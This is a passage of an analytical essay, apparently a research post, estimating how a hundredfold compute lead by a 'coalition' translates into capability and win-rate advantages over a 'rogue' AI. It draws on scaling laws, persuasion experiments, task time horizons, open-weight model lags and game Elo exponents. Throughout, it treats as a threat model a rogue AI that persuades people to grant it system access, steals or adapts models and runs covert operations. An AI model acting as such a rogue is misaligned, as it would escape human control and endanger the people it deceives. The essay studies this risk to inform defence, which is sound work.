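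A single score hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs. The index still accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But a rogue would not need to be good at everything, and one that was unusually good at finding flaws in software would be more dangerous than its overall score suggested. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and none involves an active opponent.

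### Persuasion as a test on people

Persuasion is a more direct measure of ability because the result is a change in what people think. It also matters in the rogue scenario, since an AI that could persuade people to help it would need less hardware of its own.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger models are more persuasive in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024). They had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then asked about 26,000 people, randomly assigned to read them or not, for their views. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, but the best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size added little once a model could do both reliably.

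*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied conversations, which give a model more chance to use its abilities than a single written message does. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. A tenfold increase in compute raised persuasiveness by about 1.6 percentage points, so a hundredfold advantage would add about 3 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions did so by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

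Specialised training might therefore make up for much of a rogue's disadvantage in compute, at least in political argument. The experiments are large and randomised, so they are some of the best evidence on the returns to compute, but they recorded what paid volunteers said in a survey. Someone who decides whether to give an AI access to a computer system has more to lose, and a rogue could spend weeks trying to persuade that person.

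### Translating compute into human skill

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to express the gains as differences between people, measured in standard deviations. He wanted to know what would happen after AI systems took over AI research and quickly improved their own software. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, and a person one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84% of the group.

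He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes an AI about 1.2 standard deviations better within a human profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run at 1.25 times the speed. The extra copies and speed come from more efficient software, so a developer who only spent more on training would not get them. Only the quality gain applies to the running example, where a hundredfold advantage would be worth about 2.4 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that is the difference between the median worker and roughly the 16,000th best.

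He offers four kinds of evidence, which disagree by a factor of up to six:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school and university admission exams | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

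The simplest comparison uses exam scores. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.2 standard deviations over five tests, ranging from 0.5 on the SAT, a US college entrance test, to 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. This covers only two models, and the standard deviations are for exam takers, not members of a profession.

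The figures for the o-series rest on OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times the compute of o1 and on Greenblatt's assumption that the previous step was about as large. They concern reinforcement learning on exactly the type of problem tested, so they may not apply to other skills. The AlphaGo Zero estimate comes from reading a chart of a single training run, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to 1 if the program could not search through possible moves while playing.

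The estimate from brains is the most indirect. A person whose brain is one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Multiplying brain size by ten takes about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations. If a brain ten times larger corresponds to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, compute rises a hundredfold, and the estimate falls to 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Both estimates extrapolate from small differences in brain size to a factor of ten, and both assume that larger brains cause higher IQ, which nobody has established.

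Greenblatt also considers measuring progress by rank, with each tenfold increase improving an AI's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. The two versions give different results near the top. A worker two standard deviations above the median would rank about 45,000th out of two million. A hundredfold increase would move that worker to about 11th under the standard-deviation version, but only to about 110th under the rank version. He suspects that the rank version is more accurate among the best humans but too pessimistic about AI that surpasses them. His central figure is a bit above one standard deviation, "with huge error bars".

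### Fifty IQ points per tenfold

An informal online estimate from 2026 is higher, at about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so this is about 3.3 standard deviations, nearly three times Greenblatt's figure. A hundredfold advantage would then be worth 100 points, the difference between an average person and someone smarter than anyone on record.

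On some IQ tests, the chance that a person answers a given question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over a range of roughly 25 to 70 IQ points, typically 50. AI benchmark scores usually rise from 10% to 90% in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. If these two S-curves are the same curve in different units, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to 50 IQ points, with an estimated range of 25 to 100.

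This is weaker evidence than Greenblatt's, because no one has tested it directly by giving the same unpublished questions to people and to models with known effective compute, then comparing the two curves question by question. The nearest substitute is a project that gives chatbots IQ questions kept off the internet. Their scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, each tenfold increase also added 15 to 20 points, which agrees with Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points).

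The proponent of the 50-point figure treats the lower result as a minimum because AI abilities are more uneven than human ones. A model may solve very hard questions in one part of a test while failing easy ones in another, so its total score rises slowly even if each skill improves quickly. That is a fair point, but it also undermines the comparison, because if AI skills are spread so differently from human skills, one IQ number describes a model poorly, however many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

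The assumed growth in effective compute matters just as much. With the frontier rising 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues' slope implies that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year, so fifty IQ points a year would be only about 35 per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's figure for MATH Level 5, 17 percentage points per tenfold increase, implies an even smaller gain. Going from 10% to 90% on that benchmark would take more than six orders of magnitude of training compute, which gives about 8 IQ points for each. That is probably too low, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which makes its curve wider than the curve for any one question, and because scatter between models flattens the fitted slope.

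A hundredfold advantage might be worth anywhere from 15 to 200 IQ points, depending on the method. I would not rule out either end on this evidence, but the only two estimates based on models taking tests designed for people (Greenblatt's exams and the offline IQ questions) both fall between 30 and 40 points.

### The puzzle of individual differences

All these conversions measure ability against the differences between people, which are hard to reconcile with scaling laws. Beren Millidge describes the problem in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). IQ tests are reliable, and their results correlate strongly with outcomes such as success at work. But Millidge notes that brain size varies less than twofold in the normal range, and people learn from roughly similar amounts of experience. Scaling laws would therefore predict that people differ only slightly in intelligence.

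Greenblatt's figures illustrate the mismatch. If one standard deviation of brain size is 12%, a person three standard deviations above average has a brain about twice as large as a person three below. Doubling a model's size under the Chinchilla recipe takes four times the compute, which lowers the reducible loss by 19%. At 1.2 standard deviations of skill per tenfold increase in compute, that fourfold increase should add about 0.7 standard deviations, whereas human IQ spans six standard deviations, or 90 points, over the same part of the population.

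Six standard deviations of human ability correspond to a 100,000-fold difference in effective compute at Greenblatt's rate, or about 60-fold at 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute. No one thinks human brains differ this much in raw processing power, so either something other than brain size accounts for most of the variation in ability, or the conversion is wrong.

The simplest answer is that brains differ in much more than size. A reply to *scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that researchers derive scaling laws by training the same model at different sizes with everything else held fixed. People's brains also differ in development, in the wiring between regions and in how well individual cells work, as if each training run used slightly different settings on slightly faulty chips. The effect of size is clearer in comparisons between species, such as humans and chimpanzees,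 because averaging over many individuals removes most of this noise.

The evidence on brain size supports this answer. According to Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, total brain volume correlates with intelligence at 0.3 to 0.4 in healthy volunteers, so it accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation. Similarly, Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had the same training compute but very different mathematics scores. In the index formula, people would have similar C and different b.

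It is less obvious how such small differences produce such a large range. They could if the factors multiply, since 40 separate improvements of 12% each would increase effective compute nearly a hundredfold, whereas adding them would produce a much narrower range. Another possibility is that most of the brain handles vision, movement and other automatic tasks, and the small part that does abstract reasoning varies more between people than the whole does.

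Specialisation could also explain some of the range, since a chess master has spent years building circuits for chess. But specialised circuits would not explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*.

Human differences may also be smaller than they look. An IQ score ranks people but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, and test designers choose questions that separate people. Questions that every adult can answer, such as naming the objects in a room, would show almost no variation, even though learning to answer them might take a great deal of compute. On this view, a difference of a few per cent in some underlying quantity could cover the whole range from slow to brilliant, and a modest gain in compute could carry an AI across it.

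If the human range mostly reflects the quality of the recipe, a rogue that found a better recipe could gain as much as the coalition does from its hundredfold advantage in hardware. If the range is narrow and IQ tests magnify it, the coalition's AI could be well ahead of the rogue's in the rankings that people use, even though the two are close in absolute terms. That small absolute lead could still be worth having, because the differences that IQ tests measure affect how well people do at work.

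## Why the choice of scale decides whether the gap closes

A hundredfold lead in compute can look like a shrinking, steady or growing lead in ability, depending on how we measure ability. Suppose the coalition and the rogue both increase their training compute at the same pace, so that R stays at 100. The table compares them as each side's compute grows a hundredfold, and then another hundredfold.

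| Rogue's and coalition's compute (FLOP) | Gap in loss | Gap on the capability index | Rogue's and coalition's time horizons | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ and 10²⁵ | 0.149 | 18 points | 1 minute and 25 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | 0.073 | 18 points | 25 minutes and 10.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ | 0.036 | 18 points | 10.4 hours and 260 hours | 250 hours |

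A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure for software tasks. The one-minute starting point is an illustration, and the later values assume that ten times the compute gives about five times the task length. The loss column uses the Chinchilla-type formula, and the index column uses the average slope from Ho and colleagues, converted to Epoch AI's scale.

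In every row, the coalition's model has half the rogue's reducible loss, leads by 18 points and handles tasks 25 times as long. As both models improve, the difference in loss shrinks, because half of a small loss is less than half of a large one. The difference in task length grows, because a 25-fold lead is 24 minutes when the rogue can handle one-minute tasks and 240 hours when it can handle ten-hour tasks. Someone who cares about the average quality of the next word would conclude that the rogue is catching up, while someone who cares about how large a project each side can hand to its AI would conclude that it is falling further behind.

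### How task length grows with compute

The fivefold figure comes from an informal post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which plots METR's time horizons for a range of models against estimates of their training compute, C. With both axes logarithmic, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.694. Task length therefore grew as C^0.694, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a 10^0.694, or about fivefold, increase in task length.

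The fit is loose (R² = 0.73), and the author noticed that release date predicted task length better than compute did. Several of the strongest models of the time, including o1, o3 and Claude 4 Opus, are missing because nobody had published an estimate of their training compute.

A bigger problem is that newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope reflects both. Qwen2-72B took roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. The 0.694 slope is therefore probably too steep for comparing two sides with the same algorithms. A fit to only OpenAI's GPT models gives a lower slope of 0.509, which means about 3.2 times the task length for ten times the compute. That fit uses only four points, and it still mixes the effects of compute and better algorithms.

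Results from Ho and colleagues allow a check that comes closer to holding algorithms fixed. They found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69θ − 4.58), where θ is its score on their original index. Their average slope within model families is 0.168, so the exponent on compute is 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. A hundredfold compute advantage would then give a time horizon 17 times as long. The slopes of the individual Llama families give 8 to 30 times.

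Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. A single slope, fitted to 30 data points, explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. When they corrected for Llama models of every size having trained on the same amount of text, this rose to 95%.

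This is decent evidence for a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR normally does. The line also levels off somewhat at the top. If that continues, a hundredfold compute advantage will multiply the time horizon by a smaller factor for strong models than for weak ones.

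They use the power law to argue that slower growth in compute would slow AI progress in proportion. Under OpenAI's spending projections, their model predicts that AI will be able to do one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute rather than the supply of researchers limits those experiments. On that assumption, a rogue with a hundredth of the compute for experiments would also end up with worse algorithms, unless it could copy better ones.

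Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that would make task length follow a power law in compute. Suppose a task of length n consists of n steps, each with a small, independent probability ε of failure, and one failure ruins the task. The model succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length rises as a power of compute.

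The mechanism predicts the right form of the relationship but underestimates its size. A hundredfold increase in compute halves the error rate, which would double the time horizon, whereas the estimates above put the increase at 8 to 30 times. One possible reason is that real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so a single failure doesn't have to ruin the task.

### A poor developer and a rich one

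The best-known argument that gaps close is Gundlach and colleagues' argument about loss. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The poor developer's training budget stays at $1,000, while the rich developer's grows by a factor of 3.57 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective.

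Multiplying these factors, the poor developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the rich developer's 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is

gap(t) = A·(3.92^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

where C0 is the compute both start with and A and α come from the loss formula. The floor cancels out because it is the same for both.

| Years | Rich developer's compute advantage | Gap in loss |
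|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The rich developer's lead peaks after about 3.3 years, when its advantage is 70-fold, and then shrinks even though the compute advantage keeps growing. By that time the rich developer is so close to the floor that extra compute barely helps, while the poor developer still has a lot of loss to remove. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date of the peak:

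t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57)

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the height of the peak but not its date. The loss exponent matters much more. With the older exponent of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about 10 years.

With a fixed hundredfold ratio, the gap between the rogue and the coalition shrinks from the start instead of peaking first, and it halves every time both sides multiply their effective compute by about 90. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each halving takes about two years.

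Gundlach and colleagues also consider someone who runs models without training them. By the estimates they use, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget per token can therefore soon afford the best model available, and the gap closes much faster than for someone who has to train one. A rogue that stole a model would be in a similar position.

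The data they had in 2025 only partly support the theory. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price. But when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow. They call the evidence inconclusive.

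Besides their doubts about reinforcement learning and self-generated data, they point out that a tiny difference in average loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, elementary arithmetic accounts for very few tokens in ordinary text, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

Long tasks also prolong the rich developer's lead. In the simulation, the lead lasted longer when a job required more correct answers in a row. A model that gets each answer right 80% of the time completes a job that requires five only 33% of the time.

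They suggest that governments could use the years around the peak, when only a few large organisations have the strongest models, as a "governance window" in which those organisations could work out safety procedures before everyone else catches up. They add that the same window would let a small group accumulate power.

### Meek and mighty metrics

In 2026 the same MIT group, Fogelson and colleagues, asked how far the argument extends beyond loss. They consider any performance measure P(C) that varies smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. The poor developer's compute grows as a^t and the rich developer's as b^t, with b > a > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure meek if the gap P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) shrinks to zero for every choice of a, b and C0, and mighty otherwise.

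On any metric with a ceiling, the gap between a rich and a poor developer closes as both add compute. Both scores rise towards the highest level that any amount of compute can reach. The rich developer cannot exceed that level, so the gap is never larger than the poor developer's distance from it, and that distance shrinks to zero. This argument does not depend on a scaling law, and it applies to any test with a maximum score of 100% and to loss, which cannot fall below its floor.

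A metric without a ceiling is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and mighty if it grows as fast or faster. The proof uses log log C as the axis in place of compute. After t years, the logarithm of the rich developer's compute is about t·log b and that of the poor developer's is about t·log a. Their ratio approaches log b/log a, so the difference between the two developers' values of log log C approaches the constant log(log b/log a).

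On a log log C axis, the two developers therefore end up a constant distance apart, about 0.66 with the growth rates in the previous example. The gap in performance is roughly this distance multiplied by the slope of the metric on that axis. The gap vanishes only if the slope falls to zero, which happens when the metric grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof also requires the slope to rise or fall steadily in the long run, which rules out metrics that keep speeding up and slowing down.)

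Log log C grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 4.05 at 10²⁵ FLOP and only 4.75 at 10⁵⁰. Almost any unbounded metric that people would use grows faster, so in practice the test is whether the metric has a ceiling. The result also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer.

If the ratio stays fixed at 100, the dividing line moves from log log C to log C, because the rogue and the coalition are then a constant distance apart on a log C axis. The gap closes for metrics that grow more slowly than log C, stays constant for log C itself and widens for metrics that grow faster. These are the three cases in the first table of this section. In the situation Fogelson and colleagues analyse, the ratio itself keeps growing, so the gap widens on a log-compute index. At 2025 growth rates, it would widen by about 5 points a year on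 Epoch AI's scale.

### Two engineers, one model

A change of units can often turn a meek metric into a mighty one. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. That success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the engineer eventually sees little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to delegate the longest task the agent can finish with acceptable reliability. That length has no obvious limit, so a larger model continues to have an advantage.

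They worked this out with METR's data. Both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader follows METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and the follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed because its compute budget stays fixed. Their formulas give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success rate on a one-hour task | Follower's success rate on a one-hour task |
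|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 9 | 4,300 hours | 35 hours | 99.9% | 96% |

The gap between the same two models shrinks from 32 percentage points to 4 for the engineer with one-hour tasks, but grows from under three hours to about two working years for the engineer who wants long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts. METR's trend may have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months, which would make both changes happen sooner.

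The gap between two accuracy scores can close while the ratio of their error rates stays the same. Suppose a hundredfold compute advantage halves the error rate. If a rogue gets 99% of its answers right, the coalition gets 99.5% right, and this half-point gap shrinks toward zero as both approach 100%. But over a million decisions the rogue makes 10,000 mistakes and the coalition makes 5,000, and that two-to-one ratio persists however accurate both become. Engineers use this second scale when they count reliability in "nines" (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%).

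Safety measurements have the same problem. A test might record how often a model misbehaves as a percentage, which is bounded. Fogelson and colleagues point out that each instance of misbehaviour could do more harm as models become more capable. If the harm per instance grows faster than the frequency falls, the expected harm can rise without limit even as the test results improve.

The framework doesn't cover prizes that go to whoever is best, such as a contract with one winner. The leader could win all of these with an advantage too small to notice on any other scale. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that hardware and algorithmic improvements reach everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, followers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually on a meek metric as long as some progress is shared.

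In the rogue scenario, whether to use a meek or a mighty metric depends on what each side has to do. If causing a harm takes only a fixed level of skill, the meek metric applies, and the coalition's lead only delays the rogue. Running a long covert operation, or a long investigation to uncover one, is more like the second engineer's problem.

### Converting a compute ratio into years

Time is another scale on which to express the coalition's lead. If the rogue's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the coalition's present level after t years, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

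t = ln R / ln g

Replacing g with the coalition's past growth rate gives how long ago the coalition was at the rogue's current level. The two answers agree only if both sides grow at the same rate. In the example with the rich and poor developers, the growth rates differ, and the poor developer falls further behind in years while it catches up in loss. After ten years, it is at the level the rich developer had reached 4.8 years earlier.

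Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, a tenfold advantage is worth half as many years as a hundredfold one. For R = 100 the results are:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Example of what would produce it | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Better algorithms on fixed hardware | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | More compute, no better algorithms | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | A low estimate of compute and algorithms together | 2.0 |
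| 15-fold | 5-fold from compute, 3-fold from algorithms | 1.7 |
| 30-fold | 5-fold from compute, 6-fold from algorithms | 1.35 |

Estimates of the growth in training compute agree fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at a factor of about 5 a year for the models that use the most compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a factor of about 4 a year for the largest training runs over the past decade, including a factor of about 1.5 from hardware that delivers more compute per dollar. It combines this growth with algorithmic progress to estimate that effective compute grows by a factor of 10 a year, a figure it describes as conservative.

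There is much less agreement on algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that they improve 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate comes from the falling price of running open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper compares this with an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold a year from time horizons.

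Higher estimates count more kinds of improvement. The sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues comes from scores on many benchmarks, so it includes gains from training after pretraining. They get about ninefold a year when they track the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the least compute that any model needed to reach a given score.

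That last method measures how fast followers catch up, not how fast the frontier improves. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows in advance that the goal is achievable. The method is also sensitive to a few unusual models, and newer models may score well partly because developers trained them with these benchmarks in mind. Many newer models also use more compute per question, which the analysis leaves out. The method probably overstates algorithmic progress, but it may be a better guide to how quickly a rogue with access to other people's models could close the gap.

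The disagreement matters most for a rogue that can't get more hardware. At 3.2-fold a year, it would need about four years to reach the coalition's present level. At the ends of the 90% interval, it would need about eleven years or less than two and a half.

All of these estimates assume that better algorithms help small and large developers equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that large developers gain more. At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. If the larger figure applies at about 10²⁵ FLOP and the gain rises steadily between the two scales, a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would have gained roughly a fifth as much over the decade, turning a hundredfold disadvantage into an effective 500-fold one. The factor of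 five is rough because the interpolation covers nine orders of magnitude.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a partial test, because their developers generally have less compute than the leading closed companies. Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the state of the art by about three months on average. Epoch AI's index has more recent data. For each open-weight model below, the lag is the time since any model first scored at least as high.

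| Open-weight model | Release | Index score | First model to score as high | Lag | Points behind the best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3 months | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 months | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 months | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months | 5 |

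The lag averages about four months and shows no clear trend. Each model's lag is uncertain by a month or two because the index scores are uncertain by a few points. On a log-compute index, we would expect a roughly constant lag if the ratio of effective compute stayed roughly constant.

The size of the lag is harder to explain by compute. A hundredfold compute disadvantage should put a developer 16 to 35 months behind, depending on the growth rate, but none of these models is more than seven months behind. Part of the reason is that their developers' disadvantage is smaller than a hundredfold. A four-month lag corresponds to only a two- to threefold difference in effective compute.

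DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That ratio of at least 26 implies a lag of 12 to 14 months if effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year. The model scored 145.0, a score o3 had surpassed five and a half months earlier. At the same growth rates, that shorter lag corresponds to a ratio of 3.5 to 5.

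This does not show that compute matters less than the scaling laws imply. OpenAI has not published o3's training compute, which may have been well below 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's algorithms may also have been better than the field's average. Open-weight developers can study published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so they also benefit from some of the leader's spending.

Release dates also distort the comparison. A company may test a finished model for months before releasing it, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence could be wider than it appears in the table. Benchmarks can also understate the gap, since developers can train for well-known tests more easily than for long, unfamiliar tasks.

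A rogue could use some of the same shortcuts, and it could start from an open-weight model instead of training its own. Its lag would then depend on how recent the best downloadable model was and how much it could improve that model with its compute.

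## From a gap in ability to the odds of winning

Loss, benchmark scores and time horizons measure one model at a time, so they don't directly show how often the better of two competitors wins. Researchers have studied this most closely in board games, where two programs can play each other thousands of times and every game has a clear result.

### From Elo ratings to a power law

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. A player's rating means nothing by itself, but the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

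E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The expected score is 76% with a lead of 200 Elo points, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assigns each player a positive strength γ. Player A's expected score against player B is γA/(γA + γB). Fogelson and colleagues credit Ord with picturing this as a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and drawing one ticket decides the winner. An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, r = 400 × log10(γ), so a 400-point lead means ten times as many tickets.

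Now suppose that a program's rating rises by c points whenever its training compute grows tenfold, so that r = c × log10(C) plus a constant. Setting the two expressions for r equal and solving for γ shows that strength is proportional to C^(c/400). The power c/400 is the contest exponent, β. When two programs that differ only in compute play each other, the constants cancel and the stronger side's expected score depends only on the resource ratio:

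E = R^β/(1 + R^β)

Elo ratings that rise logarithmically with compute are therefore equivalent to playing strength that rises as a power of compute, as Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. The table gives the expected score for three values of β that cover most of the experiments below.

| Compute advantage (R) | β = 0.55 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
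|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A hundredfold advantage in compute only halves the reducible loss, but with these exponents the player who has it wins nearly every game. Logarithmic returns can therefore still lead to near-certain victory. Gaining 220 rating points from ten times the compute is a steeply diminishing return, but a lead of a few hundred points is enough to win most games.

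A small advantage in each decision can add up to a large one over a game with many decisions. If the better side wins each round of a contest 55% of the time, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest, the better side wins 62% of contests that last 9 rounds, 84% of those that last 99 and 99.9% of those that last 999. β should therefore be higher in games that are longer and involve less luck. The chatbot leaderboard that Barak looked at in 2023 was probably more like a short or noisy game. If a model with a hundredth of its opponent's compute still won 35% of the comparisons there, β would be about 0.13.

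### What the experiments found

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a two-player game won by the first player to connect their two sides of the board with tokens. He trained them with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible moves. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had each pair play 1,024 games. To set perfect play at a rating of zero, he tested the best networks against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

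Networks with very little compute played no better than chance. Above that level, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute until play was perfect. Neumann and Gros later converted this slope into a β of roughly 1.3.

Jones described the result more simply, saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, which corresponds to β = 1. With β = 1.3, it would win 71%. He noticed that the two-in-three figure matches a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with 100 draws beats a player with one draw 100 times in 101. Jones suggested that skill at Hex might amount to having a pool of strategies proportional in size to compute, where the player who picks the better strategy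 wins. He regarded the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

Neumann and Gros tested two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four or five tokens. They trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times with different random seeds, and rated 1,326 agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago. For each compute budget, they took the highest-rated agent trained within it. In both games, the best agent's rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with β = 0.55.

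They could not explain why Hex has an exponent more than twice as large. The difference might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied depth and width while they varied only width. They chose not to tune their training settings, and they warn that better tuning could change the exponents, as the work on Chinchilla changed Kaplan's.

An Elo rating can mislead if all the players share the same habits, so the Connect Four result was also checked against outside opponents. These were versions of a program that can solve the game exactly, weakened by varying amounts so that they ranged from nearly random to perfect. Rating the agents against these opponents gave almost the same exponent for network size as before.

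The paper also reanalysed earlier work on simulated humanoid players learning football. The players' ratings seemed to rise with the logarithm of the amount of practice, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. Because this exponent is on data, it is only loosely comparable with exponents on compute.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the newest evidence, using two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Because these games have no opponents, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues rated agents by running them all on the same set of levels and counting the agent with the higher score on a level as the winner. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute on Starpilot and 224 on Craftax.

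| Contest | Elo points per tenfold increase | β | Expected score at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.3 | 99.7% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 94% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Simulated football (data, not compute) | 200 | 0.5 | 91% |

The exponents are strikingly similar in five of the six rows, given how little the games have in common. But Starpilot and Craftax agents never interact, so their results are closer to a comparison of race times than to a fight. All the experiments are also tiny by current standards. Jones's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest in the DeepMind study used 10¹⁹, a millionth of the coalition's 10²⁵ FLOP in the running example.

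Jones also found that in Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed the compute spent searching for moves to be cut by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. A player with a hundredth of the training compute would therefore need about 225 times as much search on every move to stay level. This works only up to a point, because a given network's rating levels off as its search grows.

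### Where extra compute stops helping

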